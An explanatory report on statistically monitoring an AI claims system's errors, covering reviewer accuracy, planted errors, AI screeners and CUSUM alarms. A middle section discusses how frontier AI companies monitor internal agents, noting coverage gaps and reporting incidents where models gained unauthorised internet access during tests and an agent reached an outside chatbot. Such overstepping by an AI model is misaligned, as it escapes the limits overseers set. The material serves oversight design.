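Some experts instead defer to AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A claims reviewer with this habit would overturn correct decisions, which lowers specificity. When the error being measured is rare, this can distort the measurement more than deferring too much.

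### How many errors reviewers catch

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others.

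Reviewers' confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether they have caught every error. If the insurer's reviewers also recognised only 39% of errors, its system would make about 630 wrong decisions on average before anyone spotted one, instead of the 250 calculated earlier for perfect reviewers.

How much people catch also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. They also raised false alarms, with 79% rejecting one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction.

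Workers who were sceptical of AI did better in that experiment, but four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. Only one in 200 of the insurer's claims is wrong, so a sceptic reviewing them would have far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an error.

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common. These were medical images, not AI decisions, and a claims file gives the reviewer more to reason about. But the insurer's errors are 20 times rarer than the cancerous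 cells, so its reviewers may well have the same problem.

There is less evidence on workload. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure made participants rely more on the AI's advice and worsened the effects of wrong advice, although automation bias was not the main bias it found. Raising review quotas may therefore not catch more errors. If the insurer's staff checked 800 files a day instead of 400 and their sensitivity fell from 90% to 45% as a result, they would find as many errors as before.

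Paying reviewers to stay vigilant may get expensive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found the pay needed rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a chance at a bonus for accuracy and saw no meaningful effect, but the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%.

### Second reviewers and planted errors

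A common safeguard is double review, in which two people judge the same file without seeing each other's answer and a more senior adjudicator settles any disagreement. This halves the number of files the team can cover, so it makes sense for hard cases or a share of the sample.

The rate of agreement between the two reviewers is easy to misread when errors are rare. Suppose both have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and that their mistakes are independent. On the insurer's claims they would agree 97.94% of the time. But each marks about 1.4% of files as wrong, and two people who did that at random would agree 97.15% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

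kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example kappa is 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Dissanayake and colleagues had two people classify participants' messages to the agent. They report only 75% agreement but a weighted kappa of 0.63, because chance agreement was much lower. A more useful figure for the insurer is the share of files marked wrong by the first reviewer that the second also marks wrong, which is only 29% in this example.

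Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement overstates quality when reviewers have all seen the same AI suggestion. More votes don't necessarily help. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, Epping and colleagues found that the majority verdict of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student. If each person is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority will usually miss it too.

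The insurer can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting files whose correct answer it already knows. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors, their sensitivity is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. The insurer must also plant correct decisions to measure specificity.

The result depends on which errors the insurer plants. If its reviewers resembled the workers in *Bias in the Loop*, it would measure a sensitivity of 82% with misspelt numbers and 31% with misapplied rules. Real errors from past reviews are therefore better to plant than invented ones. The result also depends on how densely the errors are planted. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a test with 127 planted errors, at a higher density than the 14.6% found in 800 real reports, and cautions that the scores reflect detection in a stress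 test. Reviewers who keep meeting planted errors are probably more alert than usual.

That alertness could itself be useful. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A third of the cell images had known answers, and participants got immediate feedback on those. The rest were unlabelled, and 20% of them were cancerous. When 20% of the known images were also cancerous, participants missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When half of the known images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. (Some of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, a labelling company.) Planting more errors might therefore help the insurer's reviewers catch more errors, but the insurer would have to deal with the extra false alarms.

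### Correcting the count

Imagine that reviewers with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checked all 100,000 of a day's claims:

| | Marked wrong | Marked correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Correct decisions | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

They would report an error rate of 1.4%, although the true rate is 0.5%. Of the 1,445 "errors" they found, 995 (69%) would be correct decisions. False alarms outnumber real errors, even at a false alarm rate of 1%, because there are 199 correct decisions for every wrong one.

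The observed rate is the sum of the errors caught and the false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the insurer, this is (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445/0.89 = 0.5%. The denominator measures how well the reviewers tell wrong decisions from correct ones. If it is zero, they flag both at the same rate, and no formula can recover the true error rate. When it is small, the correction becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes.

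The correction matters little when errors are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to an automated check for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The check had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and the correction raised the estimated share of flawed add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%. At the insurer's true error rate of 0.5%, a check with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 6.2% of decisions as wrong.

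When errors are rare, the insurer also needs to know the specificity precisely. Suppose it assumes 99% but the true figure is 98.5%. Reviewers would then report an error rate of 1.94%, which the formula would correct to 1.06%, about twice the true rate. If the true specificity were 99.5%, the formula would give a negative error rate. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 files that are known to be correct, which is 95 days of work for the review team.

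The insurer can spend less by having its best people recheck every file that a reviewer marks as wrong. In a month of 12,000 random reviews, that would be about 173 files, including 54 real errors. If the recheck removes the false alarms, the insurer can divide the remaining 54 by the sensitivity of 90%, which gives 60 errors in 12,000, or 0.5%. Mistakes in the sensitivity do much less harm here. If the sensitivity is really 80%, the estimate is about 11% too low.

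The recheck does not measure sensitivity, because it leaves out the files that reviewers passed. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that used a model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, makes the general point that how researchers draw a validation sample determines what it can estimate. Rechecking random passed files would work in principle, but the month's 11,827 passed files contain only about six missed errors, so planting errors is more practical.

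The insurer needs to know its reviewers' sensitivity even if they find no errors. By the rule of three, 3,000 reviews without an error put the error rate below 0.1%, but only if reviewers catch every error. At a sensitivity of 39%, the limit rises to about 0.25%, or 250 wrong decisions a day. If nobody has measured the sensitivity, a month with no reported errors sets no upper limit on the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an AI grader that reported no errors.

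## Using AI to screen every decision

An AI screener is an AI system that examines every decision another system makes and flags the suspect ones for people to review. With a screener, the insurer's reviewers can catch more than a hundred errors in their 400 daily reviews, instead of about two.

### How screening works

The screener receives the claim, the policy wording and the decision, and scores how likely the decision is to be wrong. It flags every decision that scores above a threshold the insurer sets. Staff review some or all of the flagged decisions, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones.

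Only that random sample shows how many real errors the screener misses. As with the simple flagging rule, if staff find fewer errors among the flagged decisions, either the claims system has improved or the screener has become worse at spotting errors. Planting errors, as the insurer does to test its human reviewers, would help show which has happened, but only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

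### What the insurer gains

Suppose the screener has the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (99%) as the human reviewers in the earlier table. Then 450 of its 1,445 daily flags are real errors. If staff check 400 flags at random and recognise every error among them, they catch 400 × 450/1,445, or about 125 errors a day. They miss about 325 errors in the flags they don't check and 50 that the screener didn't flag.

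The insurer therefore still leaves 375 of the 500 uncorrected. It would need 3.6 times as many staff to read every flag. If it queued the unread flags, the backlog would grow by 1,045 a day, and after 40 days reviewers would take more than 100 days to reach a new flag.

A stricter threshold might help more than a few extra reviewers. If it lowered sensitivity to 70% but raised specificity to 99.9%, the screener would flag 350 wrong decisions and about 100 correct ones each day. Staff who read 400 of those flags would catch about 311 errors, more than twice as many as with the looser threshold, even though the screener would miss 150 errors instead of 50. The looser threshold would be better if the insurer had enough staff to read all 1,445 flags it produces.

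Screening can also help staff find faults sooner. If staff review 400 random decisions a day, they need 75 days for a 95% chance of seeing an error from a fault that causes ten wrong decisions a day. If the screener flags nine of those ten, staff who read 400 of the day's 1,445 flags have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the nine on the first day. They still have to recognize it as a new kind of error among the day's 125 errors.

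### Correcting the screener's error rate

The screener flags 1.445% of decisions, but only 0.5% of all decisions are wrong, so the insurer can't use the flag rate as its error rate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct such an estimate with a small sample that people have labelled. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions.

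Let N be the number of decisions that only the screener has judged, and n the number in a random sample that people have judged too. For each decision, f is 1 if the screener flags it and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 if people find it wrong and 0 if they don't. Then:

estimated error rate = (sum of f over the N decisions)/N + (sum of (Y − f) over the n decisions)/n

The formula starts from the share of decisions the screener flags and adds the average difference between people's verdicts and the screener's. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on policy evaluation, explains that the predictions keep the variance low and the human labels remove the bias, even if the model is wrong.

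In a month of 12,000 random reviews, the insurer's staff would find about 60 errors, and the screener would have flagged about 173 of the files reviewed. The correction is (60 − 173)/12,000, or −0.94%. Adding this to the screener's flag rate of 1.445% gives about 0.5%, the true error rate.

But this estimate is less precise than one that ignores the screener. The human reviews alone give a margin of ±0.13 percentage points, and the formula gives ±0.18. People and the screener disagree on about 125 of the 12,000 files, twice the number of errors, and those disagreements add noise.

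*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying f by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the screener, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *PPI++* calculates λ from the data, and the result is essentially never worse than with either setting. For the insurer, the best λ is about 0.31, which shrinks the margin to ±0.11 points. Matching that without a screener would take about 16,600 reviews. A better screener, with a specificity of 99.9%, would make the 12,000 reviews as precise as about 45,000 without one.

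The insurer might still not want to spend all its reviews on a random sample that catches two errors a day. If staff read 300 flagged files and 100 unflagged ones each day, they catch about 93 errors. Over a month, they would also find one or two errors in the 3,000 unflagged files they read. If they find two, the screener misses between 8 and 240 errors a day, with 95% confidence. Adding the 450 errors it flags each day gives an overall error rate of about 0.46% to 0.69%, a range about as narrow as the one from 12,000 random reviews.

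All of this depends on the human reviewers' verdicts, so the insurer should hide the flags from them, just as it hides the claims system's answer. It should also put flagged and unflagged files in one queue.

### Errors that both systems make

A sensitivity of 90% is an average over all kinds of error. The 50 errors the screener misses each day could be a random tenth of the total, or they could all come from one clause that both systems misread. In the second case, screening does nothing for the claimants whose policies contain that clause.

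The screener and the claims system may make the same mistakes because they use the same underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that even different models often give the same wrong answer. Both systems may also work from the same faulty summary of the policy, or from a scanned letter with a page missing. An insurer that trains its screener on the claims system's past decisions may teach it to treat that system's mistakes as correct.

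Suppose the screener never flags the fault that spoils ten decisions a day. Staff can then find it only among the 100 unflagged files they review each day. They would need about 295 days for a 95% chance of seeing it once, compared with 75 days if they drew all 400 files at random without a screener. When there is a shared blind spot, the screener makes the insurer worse off because it shifts reviews away from the files that contain the fault.

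Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how blind spots can build up in software. AI agents write code, tests and documentation, which later agents use as a reference and reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agents consistently overlook something, the tests will eventually leave it out too. The researchers also warn that when a company switches to a new model, the monitor's rules will still be based on the old model's behaviour until somebody updates them.

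A screener from another developer would probably make fewer of the same errors as the claims system. Having it judge each claim from the original documents, without the claims system's explanation, would also help. The insurer can check whether this works by sorting the errors its random reviews find by kind and counting how many of each kind the screener flagged.

### How AI companies check their own agents

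The companies that build the most advanced AI systems use a similar arrangement for their own AI agents, which write code and run experiments with little supervision. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how a separate AI model, called a monitor, reads transcripts of what the agents have already done and flags suspicious activity. People then examine the flagged transcripts and decide what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies GovAI knows of that have published information about such monitoring.

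Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. They base their figure for Anthropic on the company's statement that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 transcripts a week, or 0.00005% to 0.0001% of the total.

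The arithmetic is correct, and 0.01% leaves a wide margin for error, but the figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that people were asked to look at 0.001% to 0.01% of coding sessions there, but they don't show the calculation.

The estimate also covers only reviews made for safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists informal monitoring during ordinary use, monitoring of proposed code changes and security monitoring as separate layers. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company, so its engineers also read a good deal of agent-written code. Apollo therefore goes too far when it omits the word "safety" and writes in its summary that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. But code review may not be an independent check, because reviewers first read the agent's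 own account of what it did and tend to go along with it, according to the analysis that Help Net Security reports.

The monitors also do not cover everything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, lists the coverage figures that Anthropic gave in that report. One monitor examined all the output of a common type of agent that reasons at length. Another examined 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of the rest. At 0.2% coverage, a monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of examining any one item, however good it is at recognising problems.

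Low coverage delayed the discovery of some serious incidents. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, the tests it runs on new models. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, Anthropic began going through its evaluation transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

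The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search. AI models went through about 481 million transcripts in two stages and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The search found four cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. One dated from January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The transcripts already existed, so most of the delay came from not examining them. Anthropic says it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

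Screeners can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran all of its human-feedback contractors' traffic, about 133 million exchanges, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of their flags, so reviewers received nothing. A later search of the retained transcripts found no evidence of concerning misuse. An absence of flags can mean either that the system made no errors or that the screener is off. An insurer can tell which by counting the decisions its screener processes each day and sending a few known errors through it.

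### The case for so little human review

The companies justify this design largely by volume. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026. If people spent one minute on each of 50 million transcripts a week, the company would need more than 20,000 full-time readers. Waiting for people also slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

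Automated monitors are fast and can cover a lot of activity. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says it uses one of its most capable models to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. Anthropic also relies on controls that act earlier, such as isolated environments for its most autonomous agents and automated review of infrastructure code before it goes live. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, offers some outside support. It concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems but depend on properties that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text.

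There are too many transcripts for people to read all 50 million, but that doesn't explain why they read only 50 of the 100,000 that the monitors flag. At ten minutes each, 50 transcripts take about one working day a week. Some surely take much longer, and a second automated stage removes false positives before people see anything. But the reviewers won't know if that stage also removes real problems.

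Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, as for the insurer, would help with common faults but not with the rare, serious misbehaviour that worries the companies most. Suppose reviewers read 500 random transcripts a week for a year, 26,000 in all, and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the rate of serious misbehaviour would be below about 0.012%. At 50 million transcripts a week, there could still be nearly 6,000 bad ones every week. Planted problems are more useful here, because reviewers don't have to wait for a rare event.

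### Testing every layer at once

OpenAI and Anthropic already use synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. GovAI argues that the published results don't show how well the whole process works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag such transcripts, but not how many get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

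Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. At the insurer, the screener flags 90% of errors, staff read 28% of the flags, and reviewers recognise 90% of the errors in the flags they read. Together, they would catch about 22% of planted errors and miss about 78%. Someone who knew only the screener's 90% sensitivity would expect just 10% to get through.

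Companies have tested the human part of this chain much less than the monitors. Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting failures in real agent transcripts, so it has some stake in this kind of test. It knows of no published test of this kind for the people who review the flags. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human review steps, and they note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

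Regulators in other fields already require similar tests. US airport security inserts images of fake weapons into screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratories don't. Such tests have the same weaknesses as the errors planted for the insurer's reviewers. Apollo cautions that they probably overstate how well real cases are detected, and GovAI that synthetic attacks are informative only if they resemble real ones. GovAI also wants companies to report how much of each type of use they monitor, since a test on well-monitored traffic provides no information about the rest.

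Apollo also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to mitigation. OpenAI reported all three for a recent incident in which one of its agents reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Nearly 90% of the time passed after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. Anthropic says its human reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed.

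These times can grow sharply when many flags arrive at once. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, the review would take almost two years. A company would presumably bring in more reviewers, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt it could keep pace with a severe incident. They suggest governments treat a lengthening delay as an alarm. The insurer could do the same if a bad release doubled its flags overnight. Its staff would have a better chance of keeping up if they grouped similar flags and read a few from each group first.

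## Noticing that the error rate has risen

Every day the insurer's staff review 400 random decisions and find about two errors. If a new release doubles the error rate from 0.5% to 1%, the system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a day instead of 500, and reviewers find about four. But even at the old rate they found four or more on one day in seven, so one such day is only weak evidence that the rate has risen. The insurer needs a rule for deciding when a run of high counts is enough to conclude that it has.

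### Control charts

A control chart plots a figure over time, here the number of errors reviewers find each day, and marks the limit of its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, describes the chart as a way to separate common-cause variation from special-cause variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a stable process, while special-cause variation has a particular source, such as a faulty release. When a point crosses the limit, an alarm goes off and people look for the source.

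A common choice is to set the limit three standard deviations above the average. At an error rate of 0.5%, the daily count averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the limit is 6.2 and seven errors in a day raise the alarm. At that error rate, chance alone causes a false alarm about once in 227 days. If the error rate doubles, each day has an 11% chance of raising the alarm, so the insurer waits about nine days for it on average. If the insurer waits for eight errors in a day instead, it gets a false alarm only once in two and a half years, but the average wait grows to 20 days.

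The chart uses only one day's errors at a time, so it can miss a rise that shows up over several days. Five errors a day for five days in a row would not trigger the alarm, although at the old error rate the chance of five such days in a row is less than one in a million.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the count has exceeded its normal level. Page developed it for industrial quality control. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, give the version for detecting a rise as:

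S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − μ₀ − K)

Here x is today's count and μ₀ is its normal average. K is an allowance that stops ordinary scatter from building up, and it is usually set to half the rise one wants to detect. The total, S, never falls below zero, so a long run of low counts can't hide a later fault. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold H.

For the insurer, μ₀ is 2 and the rise it wants to detect is 2, so K is 1. Each day it adds the number of errors found to the running total and subtracts 3. Suppose H is 6, and after the bad release reviewers find 4, 3, 5, 2, 6 and 4 errors on successive days. The total goes 1, 1, 3, 2, 5, 6, and the alarm goes off on the sixth day. The control chart would not have raised an alarm by then, because no single day reached seven errors.

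With these settings, the insurer would get a false alarm about once every 14 months and would notice the doubled error rate after about six days on average. Both figures are better than those for the seven-error limit. Raising H by one roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds only about a day to the delay. The insurer can therefore make false alarms quite rare with little added delay, as long as the fault is as large as the one it tuned the procedure for.

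### How long detection takes

There is a shortcut for estimating the delay without simulating the whole procedure. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the theory, defines the average run length as the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. If γ is that number and I is the information each observation carries about the change, then to a first approximation:

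delay in reviews = ln(γ)/I

The information per review comes from comparing how likely each result is at the two error rates. An error is twice as likely at 1% as at 0.5%, so each error found adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the evidence for a rise. A correct decision is slightly less likely at 1%, so each one subtracts 0.005. Averaging over what reviewers see once the error rate is 1% (p₁), up from 0.5% (p₀), gives:

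I = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = 0.00194

If the insurer accepts one false alarm a year, γ is 365 × 400 = 146,000 reviews, and ln(γ) is 11.9. The delay is 11.9/0.00194, or about 6,120 reviews, which takes 15 days. In that time the system makes roughly 7,650 more wrong decisions than it otherwise would have. With 4,000 reviews a day, the delay is about 2 days and the system makes about 900 extra wrong decisions.

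These figures are cautious. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM comes as close as possible to the minimum delay, to first order, as false alarms become ever rarer. *First-order optimal sequential subspace change-point detection* (2018) notes that a constant drops out of the formula in that limit. The constant matters a lot for an insurer that tolerates one false alarm a year. A threshold of ln(146,000) would produce a false alarm only once in several centuries. With a threshold that gives about one a year, the delay is about 6 days at 400 reviews a day, as in the example above, and less than a day at 4,000. The six-day delay allows about 3,000 extra wrong decisions. The first-order formula is still useful for seeing what drives the delay, and its estimate is unlikely to be too optimistic.

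Tolerating more false alarms would shorten the detection delay only slightly. If the insurer accepted one a month instead of one a year, the delay given by the formula would fall from 15 days to 12. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), another review, treats this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem of the field.

The size of the rise matters much more. A small fault can easily do more damage than a big one because it goes unnoticed for longer. Suppose the error rate goes from 0.5% to 0.6% instead of 1%, and the insurer retunes CUSUM for that. By the fuller calculation, CUSUM would need about 50 days at 400 reviews a day to raise an alarm. The fault causes only 100 extra wrong decisions a day, but they would add up to 5,000 by then, more than the larger fault causes before its alarm.

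All these calculations assume that the error rate jumps once, from a level the insurer already knows. They also assume random and independent reviews, a constant number of claims, and reviewers who give the right verdict on the day of the decision. If a verdict takes two weeks, the delay is two weeks longer. If the error rate rises gradually over months, the insurer may wait much longer for an alarm. The delays are averages, so some faults will take twice as long to detect.

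The delay depends heavily on the assumption about reviewers. If they catch 90% of errors but also mark 1% of correct decisions as wrong, the share of files they mark as wrong rises only from 1.4% to 1.9% when the true error rate doubles. This rise is much harder to detect, so the delay grows from about 6 days to about 14. Having senior staff recheck the files marked as wrong, as described earlier, removes most of the added delay.

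Watching many groups at once also means more false alarms or slower detection. If the insurer keeps a separate CUSUM for each of 40 policy types and allows each one false alarm a year, it will get a false alarm nearly every week, and staff will soon stop taking them seriously. To get back to one a year overall, each CUSUM must give a false alarm only once in 40 years. By the first-order formula, this lengthens the delay in detecting a real rise by about a third. Splitting the 400 reviews among 40 groups lengthens it far more.

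### Monitoring medical AI

Much of the published work on such alarms concerns medical AI. Prathapan and co-authors, several of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, simulated a drop in a model's average score from 0.86 to 0.83, with a daily standard deviation of 0.05. With the allowance K set to 0.6 standard deviations and the threshold to 4, CUSUM detected the drop after an average of 26.5 days, with about 404 days between false alarms. Raising the threshold to 5 lengthened the delay to 37 days and the time between false alarms to 1,251 days.

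With an allowance of 1 standard deviation and a threshold of 4, the delay rose to 184 days. The drop was only 0.6 standard deviations, less than the allowance, so the total reached the threshold only through a chance run of bad results. An insurer that tunes its alarm for large faults can also expect long delays in detecting small ones.

Prathapan and colleagues also tested a real model that looks for cancer on mammograms. They fed it 100 cancer-free examinations a day and, after 60 days, began to filter the images. CUSUM noticed within three or four days on average, with 285 to 990 days between false alarms, depending on the threshold. These were easy conditions, since the change was sudden and the researchers knew the right answer for every image. (The filter actually made the model better at recognising healthy patients. An alarm of this kind detects a change in either direction.)

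*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 5 days in detecting a change of 1.5 standard deviations, with 293 days between false alarms. The insurer's rise from two errors a day to four is about 1.4 standard deviations, so detecting it in six days looks realistic, at least for an abrupt fault. *AIM-CU*, a software tool for monitoring medical AI, takes the false-alarm rate that a hospital will accept, chooses the settings and estimates the delay.

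CUSUM needs a period of normal operation to establish the average and the scatter. Prathapan and colleagues call this requirement a limitation. If the insurer's system misreads a clause from its first day in service, those errors are counted as part of the normal level and never set off an alarm.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that covers this case. The position paper describes current monitoring of clinical AI as manual, sporadic and reactive. It cites a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. That review examined gaps in manufacturers' reporting, so some of the other 91% may monitor their tools without reporting it. Even so, 9% is low for products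 whose mistakes can injure people.

Dolin and colleagues want developers to treat monitoring as a set of statistical tests with stated error rates. One test asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin, τ, since before release:

no alarm while M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ is performance before release and M₁ is performance now. A second test compares M₁ with a fixed minimum, whatever the system's performance used to be. The second would catch the clause the insurer's system had always misread, if it caused enough errors. A third compares the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions across kinds of patient, because a fault in one group can leave the average unchanged.

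The case for stated error rates seems strong, because an organisation that glances at a dashboard now and then can't say how large a fault it would notice, or how soon. But a test designed for a single comparison produces too many false alarms when it is repeated. An insurer that ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day on fresh data would get a false alarm about every 20 days. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many simultaneous monitors, and Page's procedure avoids the problem by setting the time between false alarms directly.

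They also list their framework's limits. It needs correct answers to compare the model's output against, and these are scarce in medicine too. Gradual decline is hard to detect with limited data, especially in a small group of patients. The framework covers models that predict a diagnosis or a risk. It does not address the problems raised by language models, whose output varies and can include invented facts. An insurer could still use the tests on a language model's decisions to approve or deny claims, but not on the explanations in its letters.

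### Faster signals

Reviewing files takes time, so organisations also watch for signs that are quicker to collect. All of them miss some people's errors.

| Signal | Typical timing at the insurer | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the claims coming in | Same day | Faults in the system itself, such as a bad release |
| Change in the share of claims denied | Same day | Wrong denials that wrong approvals offset, and faults in small groups |
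| Staff overriding the system | Hours to days | Decisions no employee handles, and errors that staff go along with |
| Complaints | Days to weeks | Errors that people don't notice or don't report, and overpayments |
| Successful appeals | Weeks to months | The same, plus errors against people without the time or documents to appeal |

The first signal in the table concerns drift, which is a change after release that alters a system's error rate. The change can be in the inputs or in how they relate to correct answers. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, such as when a storm brings the insurer thousands of roof claims. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, such as when more of the claims are fraudulent. In concept drift, the same input now has a different right answer,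 such as when a court rules that a clause means something else.

An insurer can detect a surge in roof claims by tracking incoming claims, without reviewing any decisions. This tracking would miss a court ruling that changes how claims should be decided, because the claims look the same as before. It would also miss a software release that misreads a policy clause, because the fault is in the software.

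Inputs can also change without any rise in errors. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detection methods on chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 emerged. Performance alone was a poor guide to whether the images had drifted, and the methods' success depended heavily on sample size and patient features. A change in inputs is therefore a good reason to review more files of the new kind, but it is weak evidence of how many decisions are wrong.

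The system's own outputs can be more informative. Suppose the insurer normally denies 10% of its 100,000 daily claims, and the bad release adds 500 wrong denials a day. Daily denials rise from 10,000 to 10,500, an increase of more than five times the standard deviation expected from chance alone. The insurer could in principle notice this on the first day, but denials also vary with the weather, the day of the week and the mix of policies, so 500 more may not stand out.

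*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study in medical imaging, tried to remove this kind of variation. For each scan, it predicted how likely the AI was to report a finding, based on details such as the patient's age and sex. It then ran a CUSUM on the difference between prediction and output to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive report. The insurer could similarly predict denials from the type and size of claim. People would still need to read some files, because a higher denial rate could mean that more claims are invalid.

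Overrides are a by-product of ordinary work, so when a claims handler reverses a denial during a phone call, the insurer gets an expert opinion at no extra cost. But handlers see only the cases that reach them, and the experiments on automation bias suggest they will accept some of the system's mistakes. A fall in overrides may mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped questioning it.

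Complaints can be a surprisingly strong signal. Suppose the insurer receives 50 complaints a day and 2% of wrongly denied claimants complain. The extra 500 wrong denials then produce 10 more complaints, which is 1.4 times the normal daily scatter. This signal is as strong as the one from reviewing 400 random files and requires only counting, although it arrives later. If the insurer sorts complaints by subject and normally gets one a day about the clause in question, ten more would be obvious at once.

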